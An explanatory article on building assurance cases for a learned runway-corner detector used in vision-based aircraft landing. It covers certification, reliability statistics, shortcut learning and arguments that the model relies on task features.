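# Assurance cases for machine learning: showing that a model relies on task features before certification

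## What is an assurance case, and which model serves as the example?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Several industries rely on assurance cases, and *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), lists standards and guidance from nuclear power, rail, road vehicles, medical devices, defence and offshore oil. In Australia, an operator may not build or run an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force for that stage.

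In most of these systems, an engineer specified the behaviour. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and it is not obvious what an argument about it should contain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a minimum argument for one such network, which finds the corners of a runway in a camera image. The argument should show that the network represents task features separately from incidental appearance, and that its output depends mostly on the task features.

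### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the three main parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim at issue.

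Two other parts of the case, context and assumptions, limit what the claim covers. Context sets the scope, such as the weather and distances for which the claim should hold. An assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported, and the claim stands only if the assumption is true.

Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram. The most common drawing convention is goal structuring notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines. In this notation a claim is a "goal" and a reference to an item of evidence is a "solution". A minimal example for the runway model has three boxes:

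```
+-----------------------------------+          +-------------------------------+
| GOAL G1                           |          | CONTEXT C1                    |
| The model's median corner error   | -------> | Approach in clear weather,    |
| on runway images is below two     |          | 280 m to 6,000 m from the     |
| pixels.                           |          | runway threshold              |
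+-----------------------------------+          +-------------------------------+
                  |
                  v
+-----------------------------------+
| SOLUTION Sn1                      |
| Test results for 47,472 images    |
+-----------------------------------+
```

In a formal diagram, the goal is a rectangle and the solution is a circle. A solid arrowhead marks support and a hollow one marks context. The goal must be a full proposition, since only a proposition can be true or false, while the solution is a noun phrase that refers to a document. An assumption would appear in an oval marked with the letter A, attached to the goal. The runway model needs at least one assumption, which is that an earlier stage has already cropped the picture to the part containing the runway.

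Real cases have many more boxes. A broad goal such as "the landing system is acceptably safe" splits into narrower goals, and a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, can give the reason the narrower goals together establish the broad one. The diagram may not contain loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

None of this guarantees that the argument is sound. According to the SCSC standard, the notation only documents what the people making the argument assert. Similarly, the international standard on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, defines terms and a top-level structure but places no requirements on the quality of the content, according to *Systems and software engineering* (2022), iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the second edition. Drawing the argument helps a sceptical reader see which parts to question. In the example, such a reader might ask whether a median is the right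 measure, since half the images could have large errors without changing it.

The SCSC guidance lists the readers of an assurance case as the developers, the companies that integrate or operate the system, the assessors (certification bodies, auditors and regulators) and members of the public whom the system may affect. These readers use the case to decide whether to deploy or change the system and when to retire it, so its authors must keep it up to date. They must also report known deficiencies and any evidence against a claim, and must amend the argument or weaken the claim if such evidence turns up.

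### Certification

For an aircraft, the most important assessor is the certifying authority. *Definitions* (2009), an article of an aviation regulation that the EU has since replaced, defined certification as any form of recognition that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements, together with the issue of a certificate to that effect. Article 11 of the current regulation, which appears in *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires certification and a type certificate for the design of a product and for changes to that design.

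A type certificate covers a design, not a single aircraft. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, it certifies that the type "meets the safety and environmental protection requirements set by the EU". EASA's *From idea to the sky* lists four stages in the process. First, the design organisation presents the project, and the requirements in force on the date of application become the "certification basis". Second, the applicant proposes a certification programme, including how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement and with any conditions for novel features. Third, the applicant demonstrates compliance. The fourth stage is technical closure. An assurance case is one way to organise the material for the third stage.

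The safety target for transport-category aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Valentin and colleagues note that actual fatal accident rates come within a factor of ten to a hundred of that target. They attribute this record to a habit of specifying and understanding every step of a component, in both hardware and software.

### What a learned component changes

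In conventional aviation software, an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise those lines. Suppose the software must ignore taxiways. If a reviewer asks where that happens, the engineer can point to a condition in the program.

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers write code for the training procedure and a general-purpose network, but they do not write the behaviour itself. The procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match labelled examples. Even if the finished network ignores taxiways, no single line of code or weight makes it do so, so engineers cannot trace that requirement to a specific part of the implementation.

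Lee and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general: developers do not engineer them line by line to a full specification, and they discover the systems' capabilities after training. The argument focuses mainly on generative models, and part of it does not apply to a runway finder. For example, Lee and colleagues worry about outside vendors who update a model without notice, but an aircraft manufacturer could freeze the weights of a small vision network before certification. The concern about traceability still applies, because freezing the weights does not make the network traceable.

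### From four corners to a position

Vision-based landing uses an onboard camera to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. According to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), it is attractive because it needs none of the ground equipment of an instrument landing system and does not rely directly on satellite navigation.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design with three stages. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. The second stage locates key points inside that box, such as the runway's four corners, and the third computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). The third stage can be ordinary geometry with no machine learning. The model of Valentin and colleagues performs the second stage. It takes one image and returns the image coordinates of four runway corners.

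The geometry starts from a pinhole camera. A point that lies a distance *x* ahead of the camera and *y* to the side appears in the image at an offset of *f·y/x* from the centre, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Surveyed coordinates supply the true position of each corner on the ground, so a computer can predict where the corners would appear from any candidate pose. It then searches for the pose whose predictions fit best. In the notation of Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, an earlier system by an overlapping team, the problem is

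$$(\hat{p}, \hat{R}) = \arg\min_{p,R} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert y_i - \mathrm{project}(\xi_i, p, R) \rVert^2$$

Here *p* is the position, *R* the rotation, ξ*ᵢ* the known location of corner *i* on the ground, and *yᵢ* the model's estimate of that corner's location in the image. Four corners give eight measurements for the six unknowns in the pose, so there is little redundancy to compensate for a bad measurement.

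Small errors in the image become large errors in distance. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,024 pixels across, *f* is about 887 pixels. From 3 km away, a runway 45 m wide spans about 13.3 pixels. If the corner estimates make it two pixels too wide, the same formula puts the aircraft at about 2,610 m, nearly 400 m too close. The sideways error is much smaller, about 7 m if all the corners shift two pixels to the left and the camera's orientation is known. A full solver uses every corner, not just the width, but the order of magnitude agrees with Valentin and colleagues, who say that for a typical approach and camera, errors above two pixels may put the pose off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

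The problem is worse at low altitude, where the camera views the runway at a very flat angle and small changes in the image can greatly change the solution. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) report in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* that standard numerical solvers typically work at approach angles of at least one degree.

### The images

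The training and test images come from LARDv2, a public dataset that Bougacha and colleagues built. It holds around 110,000 synthetic images, each 1,024 pixels square, of runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports. The camera is between 280 m and 6,000 m from the runway threshold (the start of the part used for landing), within a few degrees of a normal approach path. The weather is always good, partly because some of the image generators cannot simulate night or bad weather. The dataset reserves about half of the airports for testing, so that a model cannot score well by memorising specific airports.

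LARDv2 draws on five generators, and the runway study uses four of them. X-Plane is a flight simulator with modelled three-dimensional scenery. ArcGIS and Bing Maps supply satellite photographs, which the software lays over the terrain. Google Earth Studio combines satellite imagery with three-dimensional buildings. A shared scenario file fixes the aircraft's pose, the airport and the time, and each tool renders the same scenario. The team discarded pictures with missing markings or distorted ground, so the sets do not match image for image, but they show the same task with visibly different colours, textures and lighting.

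The labels needed extra work because the same coordinates can fall in slightly different places in different tools, and a corner that is a few metres off is useless as a label. So Bougacha and colleagues took an image of each runway end from directly above in each tool, trained a detector to find the threshold markings, and computed a separate set of corner coordinates for each tool.

Valentin and colleagues made two changes before training. The first was for airports with parallel runways, which account for about 64% of the dataset. When two or three runways are in view, the model cannot determine which one the pilot wants, so the team painted a small square in the top-left corner of the image: red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

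The second change is the crop, which is needed because the model takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than the original pictures. The team assumed that an earlier stage would find the rough location of the runway, and simulated that stage by drawing random windows until one contained the whole runway with a margin. If the runway was too large for the window, they shrank the image first, so one pixel of the crop covers more than one pixel of the original. Every accuracy figure for the model therefore applies only to crops that contain the runway. In an assurance case, this would be the assumption in the oval, and somebody would have to show that it holds with a separate argument about the earlier stage.

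### The model and its output step

The network is a vision transformer called DINOv2-S. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, or patches, and computes a list of numbers for each. DINOv2-S divides the crop into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Its many layers combine information across patches and produce a vector of 384 numbers for each patch, called a patch embedding.

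The 2025 system used a convolutional network, an older kind of vision model. The team replaced it because each vector in such a network mixes information from a whole region of the image, which makes the vector hard to analyse directly. Researchers have had more success analysing the vectors inside transformers, using methods such as dictionary learning, which splits each vector into a few recurring components.

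A short output step, the "head", turns the 256 embeddings into corner positions. It uses an operation called soft-argmax, and for each corner *k* it does three things. It scores every patch by multiplying the embedding *z_p* with a learned vector *w_k*. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by the softmax function. Then it takes the weighted average of the patch centres *c_p*:

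$$(\hat{u}_k, \hat{v}_k) = \sum_{p=1}^{256} \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{\exp(w_k^{\top} z_p)}{\sum_{q=1}^{256} \exp(w_k^{\top} z_q)}$$

To illustrate the arithmetic for the horizontal coordinate, suppose that three neighbouring patches have scores of 0, 2 and 1 for one corner, and that all other scores are so low that their weights are negligible.

| Patch centre (pixels) | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × centre |
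|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 9.5 |
| 119 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 79.2 |
| 133 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 32.5 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.000 | 121.2 |

The estimate is 121.2 pixels, a little to the right of the middle patch's centre, so a grid with 14-pixel spacing can give positions to a fraction of a pixel. But if a patch at the far left edge, centred on pixel 7, had just 1% of the weight, the estimate would move by more than a pixel, so an accurate model has to give almost no weight to distant background.

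The head has four vectors of 384 numbers, or 1,536 trainable parameters, and soft-argmax adds none. Valentin and colleagues kept it small on purpose. Each vector measures only how far an embedding points in one direction, and the head combines patches only by averaging their positions. It cannot detect whether two edges meet or compare one runway with another, so the embeddings must already contain whatever distinguishes the near left corner from the far left corner. Analyzing the embeddings therefore covers nearly everything the output depends on, although it does not explain how the earlier layers computed them.

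Each embedding belongs to a fixed place in the image, but it can hold information from elsewhere. The coloured square, for example, occupies part of one patch, and the head scores each patch separately. The square can therefore steer the answer towards the correct runway only if the earlier layers carry its information to the patches where the runways are.

### Accuracy

The team trained two variants. The pretrained one started from weights that DINOv2-S had acquired on a large general image collection, without labels, and then trained on runway images for 30 passes through the data. The other started from random weights and trained for twice as long. For each variant they repeated the training with five random seeds. The errors are distances in pixels, with the variation across seeds:

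| Variant | Training mean | Training median | Test mean | Test median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.1 | 4.4 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.0 |
| From scratch | 1.7 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 7.4 ± 0.2 | 3.2 ± 0.1 |

The mean covers all visible corners. For the median, the team first averaged the corner errors within each image, then took the median across images. Valentin and colleagues call the pretrained median of 1.9 pixels typically acceptable for computing a pose, but it is only just inside the two-pixel mark, and half of the test images have an average error of 1.9 pixels or more. The mean is more than twice as high because of a long tail of images in which something hides the runway or part of it lies outside the frame.

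The two variants have nearly the same mean error on the training images, at 1.6 and 1.7 pixels. On the test images, the mean error of the model trained from scratch is about 70% larger than that of the pretrained model.

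## Why is a good score on test data not enough?

A test set is finite, so even a perfect score can only rule out failure rates above a certain level, and aviation's target is far below that level. A score is also little evidence of how a model reaches its answers. A model can score well by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the available images but will be absent or misleading in service.

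### Three billion hours

Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Engineers who have seen *n* failure-free hours can reject any rate at which such a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

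This is the rule of three, which also works for separate trials instead of hours. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

For a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the rule gives three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. The table shows the same calculation for three levels of severity from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

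| Severity of failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft, nonstop | 1,000 aircraft, nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (smaller safety margins, possible injuries) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous (serious or fatal injury to a few people) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic (multiple deaths) | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

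The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the strictest target comes from taking a maximum rate of one accident in ten million hours for the whole aircraft and dividing it among roughly a hundred failure conditions, each of which could cause an accident.

A vision model might not have to meet that target alone. Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so designers would combine the model with other equipment, and each part could have a weaker target. But multiplying their failure rates to get a combined rate is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point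 out that some inputs are hard for every version of a program, so even versions from separate teams tend to fail together. Two vision models might both fail on the same faded runway markings.

Littlewood and Strigini also derive the billion-hour result in a second way. An observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the probability of surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance of surviving as long again is therefore only even, so the observer must see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more. Other evidence could justify a more favourable starting opinion, but Littlewood and Strigini think that the usual kinds, such as the developers' past record, add only modest confidence.

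Testing a model on images is easier than testing an aircraft, but showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would still take too many images. Assume that the runway model processes ten images a second, that one bad image is enough to cause a failure, and that errors on different images are independent. The required rate is then about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image, and the test would need about 108 trillion images without a failure. Even if the model made no serious error on any of its 47,472 test images, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 15,800 images. These assumptions are crude, since consecutive frames look alike and a later stage could reject an isolated bad estimate, but no plausible correction would close a gap of nine orders of magnitude. A large computer cluster could process 108 trillion images, but finding that many independent samples of real approaches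 would be much harder.

The rule of three also assumes that the test data are drawn from the conditions of real use. Engineers call the distribution of those conditions the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explicitly includes this profile in its estimates of a model's reliability. The runway images all show good weather. If 1% of landings take place in haze and the model fails in one out of ten of those, haze alone would cause one failure per thousand landings, and no amount of clear-weather testing would reveal it.

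If engineers retrain the model to correct a failure, they cannot simply carry over the hours they have accumulated, because the new weights might contain a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain high confidence that a repair has not introduced a fault seems to be another long run without failures.

Conventional flight software could not pass a three-billion-hour test either. In its guidance, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, and allows applicants to use development assurance instead. They check the requirements and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. Development assurance is difficult without traceability. Valentin and colleagues observe that, for neural networks, engineers often rely instead on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training.

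### Two models with the same score

Suppose that every label from one of the four runway image sources is one pixel too far to the left. Two models both locate the painted corners, but the second also detects the source from its colours and shifts its answer one pixel to the left to match the faulty labels. This shift improves its score on held-out images, because they come from the same sources and have the same fault. Testing on different airports would not expose the problem. If a real camera produced images with colours like that source's, the shift would introduce a one-pixel error.

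Geirhos and colleagues described this problem as shortcut learning in 2020. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adopts their definition of a shortcut as a rule that works on data resembling the training set but fails on data that do not. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent shortcut learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. If cars and highways nearly always appear together in the dataset, the classifier can score well on both training and held-out images.

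D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Engineers then cannot tell from the score which of these models they have. For example, the five pretrained runway models differ only in their random seed and have almost the same median test error, but they may not all find the corners in the same way.

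### Cases from medical imaging

Many documented shortcuts come from medical imaging, where hospitals differ in their equipment, routines and patients. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several, including the hospital where staff took a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and surgical pen marks in photographs of skin. Another is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain will do well on patients whose condition doctors have already found.

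*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a well-known Covid-19 case that DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so a model could improve its score by using differences between the collections, such as the amount of empty space above a patient's shoulders.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, showed that a classifier can inherit this kind of fault from a pretrained model. They combined 2,597 X-rays without Covid-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a GitHub collection that included both infected and uninfected patients. They then trained a classifier to detect Covid-19 from the representations of an existing model, PubMedCLIP. Its accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified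 every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the uninfected patients in that collection as infected.

The team then calculated which parts of two X-rays made their PubMedCLIP representations similar. In the pairs of infected patients they show, the similarity came from text on the images. PubMedCLIP had this tendency before anyone trained the Covid-19 classifier, so other classifiers that use it could have the same fault. The pretrained runway model also starts from weights learned from other images, although Valentin and colleagues then adjusted the whole network on runways.

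More recent work concerns pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue for use in many diagnostic tasks. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that every model they evaluated strongly encoded the hospital an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, there were ten models, and the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for nine of them. Some differences between hospitals' images are visible to the naked eye. In examples from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one hospital is markedly more purple than the same type of tissue from another.

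*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a representation can contain information that no prediction uses, so encoding the hospital does not by itself show that a model uses it as a shortcut. Errors are stronger evidence. When classifiers built on these models confused one cancer type with another, De Jong and colleagues found that the mistakes were not random and could attribute them to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. Kömen and colleagues later examined 20 models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. In controlled experiments, they linked the hospital to the diagnosis in the data and found that greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors.

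### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

If a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at exactly 8:14, they get the time right by luck. Many philosophers would say this person doesn't know the time, because looking at the same clock a minute later would have given the wrong answer. They call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false, a technical sense of the word unrelated to accidents.

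Vandenburgh applies this condition to machine learning. Suppose a bird classifier relies on water in the background and correctly labels a picture of a gull at sea. It would still output "gull" if a warbler replaced the gull against the same water. The original label was therefore correct but unsafe, even if gulls and water nearly always go together. Similarly, a runway model that relies on the colour of the surrounding grass may be correct in spring but wrong on the same approach after a dry summer.

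A background cue does not always make an answer unsafe. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a model receives *x* and an irrelevant input *y*, each either 0 or 1, and must report the value of *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, *y* can raise *z* from 1 to 1.3, but it can never change the answer. The runway model returns coordinates, with no threshold to absorb a small disturbance, so the background makes its answer unsafe if it can move the coordinates further than the pose calculation can tolerate.

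Reliabilists think that requiring a model to rely on task features demands too much. They hold that people are justified in trusting a process that gives a high proportion of correct answers in the conditions where they use it, and that an odd internal cue matters only if it lowers that proportion. This is a reasonable position for an airline passenger, who cares more about the accident rate than about why the model was right. But nobody can directly measure a failure rate of one in a billion. If a model relies on a shortcut, engineers have reason to expect that the rate they measured in testing will not hold in service.

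Safety is also a limited requirement, because it concerns only situations close to the actual one. Vandenburgh argues that a model need not withstand every input a skilled attacker could construct, unless such attacks are likely where people use it. For a landing system, worn paint and unusual light are close possibilities, while a decoy runway is a remote one at most airports.

### What stress tests can find

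Engineers can expose many shortcuts without examining the model's internals. In the Covid-19 case, scoring the two collections separately was enough. Kauffmann and colleagues also noticed that CLIP, a general-purpose image model, relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage truck pictures. When they pasted a logo onto every truck picture in their test, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For the runway model, engineers could train on three image sources and measure the error on the fourth, or collect pictures from a real aircraft.

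Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can often reduce it. The pathology work uses a robustness index, which is high when images with similar representations share a tissue or cancer type and low when they share only a hospital. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the index for every model in the study, by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9. The models' ability to separate the biological classes changed comparatively little. These results are substantially better than those from 2025, and they came from tests and training that targeted known differences between laboratories.

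Such methods depend on someone identifying the difference first. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes a simple correction that leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adjusts the classifier separately for each shortcut group, but an engineer must know what the groups are. Looking at the images may not be enough to find them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that researchers have predicted patients' race from medical images in which human experts could see no sign of it.

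Kauffmann and colleagues tested a change that few test plans would include. They built a simple detector that finds manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of sound ones. It missed 4% of defects. When they replaced the routine that shrinks the photographs with a better one, which avoids the distortion of crude shrinking, it missed 26%. The detector had relied partly on very fine detail, including detail in the background, and the better routine removed that detail. The runway system also shrinks some of its images.

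Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions, because just twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations. They also cannot rely on testing only the extremes. A beam that holds twice its intended load will hold the intended load, but software has no comparable measure of stress, and Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing as more useful for finding faults than for measuring dependability. A runway model that works in thick haze might still fail in light haze with an unusual colour.

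Looking inside the model can suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Kauffmann and colleagues changed the shrinking routine after calculating that fine detail contributed to the defect detector's output. They analysed PubMedCLIP without needing to know which collection an X-ray came from, but a person still had to recognise that printed text has nothing to do with Covid-19. That judgement is harder when an internal feature does not correspond to anything so familiar.

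## What must the argument claim about the model's internals?

A finding about a model's internals is useful in an assurance case only if it supports a claim that connects to the rest of the case. Existing structures for machine-learning cases have a place for such a claim but do not specify its content.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case while a model is under development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds a worked example about a car that must detect stop signs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) still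 lists AMLAS and an extension, AMLAS-r, among recent methods.

| Stage | What the developers must show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements fall to this component, and in what environment | Detect any stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | Mean average precision (a detection score) of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
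| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs from data for British roads, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | That the type of model, its settings and the development process are appropriate | Start from a network for a self-driving truck, and record why |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on inputs the developers have not seen | Find the level of fog at which precision drops below 0.90 |
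| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold on the real hardware and throughout the system's life | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

For the runway model, Stage 1 might require the position estimate to stay within a certain distance of the true position. Stage 2 would translate this into a limit on corner error, such as two pixels. Under AMLAS a threshold must represent safe operation, so the developers would have to derive the two pixels from the geometry of the approach, even if two pixels is a good score for this kind of model. Stage 2 must also require robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

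In Stage 5, the developers must support each requirement with tests, formal verification or both. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the model has some property, for example that small changes to an image never change the answer. Both methods have gaps. Paterson and colleagues note that formal methods do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications. Even where a proof is possible, the proven property may not be the one users need. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user learns little about performance in rain from a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06.

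The verification argument could include evidence about the model's internals. Developers may add other kinds of verification if they include an argument and evidence for them, and Paterson and colleagues call such additions desirable because tests are unlikely to cover every case. The 2021 guidance already has one example, neuron coverage, which records which of a network's units become active on a set of inputs, much as a software team records which lines of code its tests have run. Coverage helps engineers find unusual inputs, but it doesn't show whether an active unit responds to the runway or to the colour of the grass.

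Developers could instead make reliance on task features a separate safety requirement in Stage 2. Hawkins and colleagues allow this for properties such as interpretability, but only with a clear link to safety outcomes. In the runway case the link is indirect, because a model that uses colour and gets the corners right harms nobody on that approach. Its use of colour matters because the accuracy may not last. Evidence about which features the model uses therefore fits more naturally in Stage 5, in support of a robustness requirement.

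The argument for formal verification is a good template for the rest of the developers' argument. Anyone who offers a proof must also show that the formal property captures the intent of the requirement and that the mathematical model in the proof represents the real network. Similarly, anyone who offers an analysis of internal features must show that the features represent the real network and that relying on the right ones is related to robustness.

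### Explanations and other evidence

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument that a model is sufficiently interpretable. Developers must show that they use the right explanation method and that explanations reach the right audience in a suitable format, at the right time and in the right setting. The method must also be faithful, which means it must accurately represent how the model works. An explanation can convince people without being faithful. Ward and Habli report three known problems with explanations constructed after training: they may miss causal relationships, quite different explanations may fit the same model equally well, and a small change to the input may change the explanation a lot.

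Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease, which has two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, and the sequence resembles their own way of working. Ward and Habli count the system's logic as transparent even though nobody has interpreted either network. The runway model has a similar division, because its small output step receives only the patch embeddings, but a person can't read those embeddings directly as they can a tissue map.

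For a landing system, the audience would be the certification reviewer, who needs an explanation of the model's general behaviour before approving it. The case needs Ward and Habli's claim that the explanation is faithful, and then a further claim about what it reveals. Interpretability is the wrong top claim, because a model that relies on the colour of the grass could be perfectly interpretable, and the interpretation would be a reason to reject it.

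Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sorts the available evidence into four categories:

1. direct measurements of the failure rate;
2. evaluations of particular weaknesses in the model, such as poor robustness or errors that cluster in certain conditions;
3. measures that catch errors during operation;
4. measures during design, such as better training data or a narrower operating domain.

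Burton holds that no category is normally sufficient on its own. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient on their own.

Evidence about internals mostly falls into the second category. Leaving out the measures taken during operation, Burton's argument has this form:

$$(E_1 \ge VT_1) \land \dots \land (E_n \ge VT_n) \;\Rightarrow_{\text{ind}}\; 1 - \lambda \ge AC$$

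Each *E* is a measured property of the model, and each *VT* is the target value for that property. The failure rate is λ, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability that the system works correctly. For the runway model, *E*₁ might be the share of test images with an error below two pixels, and *E*₂ the share of the output that depends on task features. The subscript "ind" stands for inductive, meaning that the measurements make the conclusion more credible but do not prove it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants evidence that makes it as small as possible.

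He is cautious about looking inside models because such measures may not correspond to anything that causes errors, though they can increase confidence in other analyses. But the pedestrian detector in his own example raises false alarms because of spurious correlations in the training data, and the metric he gives for this weakness is "conceptual disentanglement". Separating task features from appearance is a form of disentanglement, but it addresses his concern only if the developers also show how the separated features affect the output.

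### The two claims

Valentin and colleagues combine these two requirements. They argue that a model is assurable only if one can check that it represents contentful features distinctly from stylistic ones (the separation claim) and that its output "relies mostly on contentful features" (the reliance claim). A contentful feature is an internal feature that tracks structure belonging to the task, such as a runway edge, a threshold marking or the horizon. A stylistic feature tracks incidental appearance, and their examples include colour grading, haze and the lighting at different times of day.

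The separation claim allows the model to represent style, such as the colours of a particular simulator, as long as it does so in features separate from the task features. But separation is of little use without reliance, since a model might represent runway edges clearly and then not use them. Reliance is also hard to assess without separation, because there is no good way to decide whether a single feature that responds to "runway edge in this simulator's colours" counts as task or style.

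The words "able to check" set a standard for the evidence as well as for the model. A network that used only runway edges would not be assurable in this sense, however well it worked, if nobody could break its embeddings down into recognisable features.

In their conclusion, Valentin and colleagues give a narrower version of the reliance claim, which requires the output step to place most of its weight on contentful atoms. An atom is one of the recurring components that dictionary learning finds in the embeddings. The output also depends on which atoms are active in which patches, and on how soft-argmax converts scores into positions. The assurance case should include the broader version of the claim because a certification reviewer cares about the output.

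### Defeaters

Before accepting either claim, a reviewer should look for reasons to doubt it, which assurance engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". Its defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, according to what they attack. For the reliance claim, they might look like this:

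| Type | Target | Example for the runway model |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Removing one colour feature moves the corners by five pixels |
| Undermining | The evidence | A bug in the analysis code leaves out the images from one source |
| Undercutting | The inference | The analysis is accurate, but it measures how active a feature is and not what the feature does |

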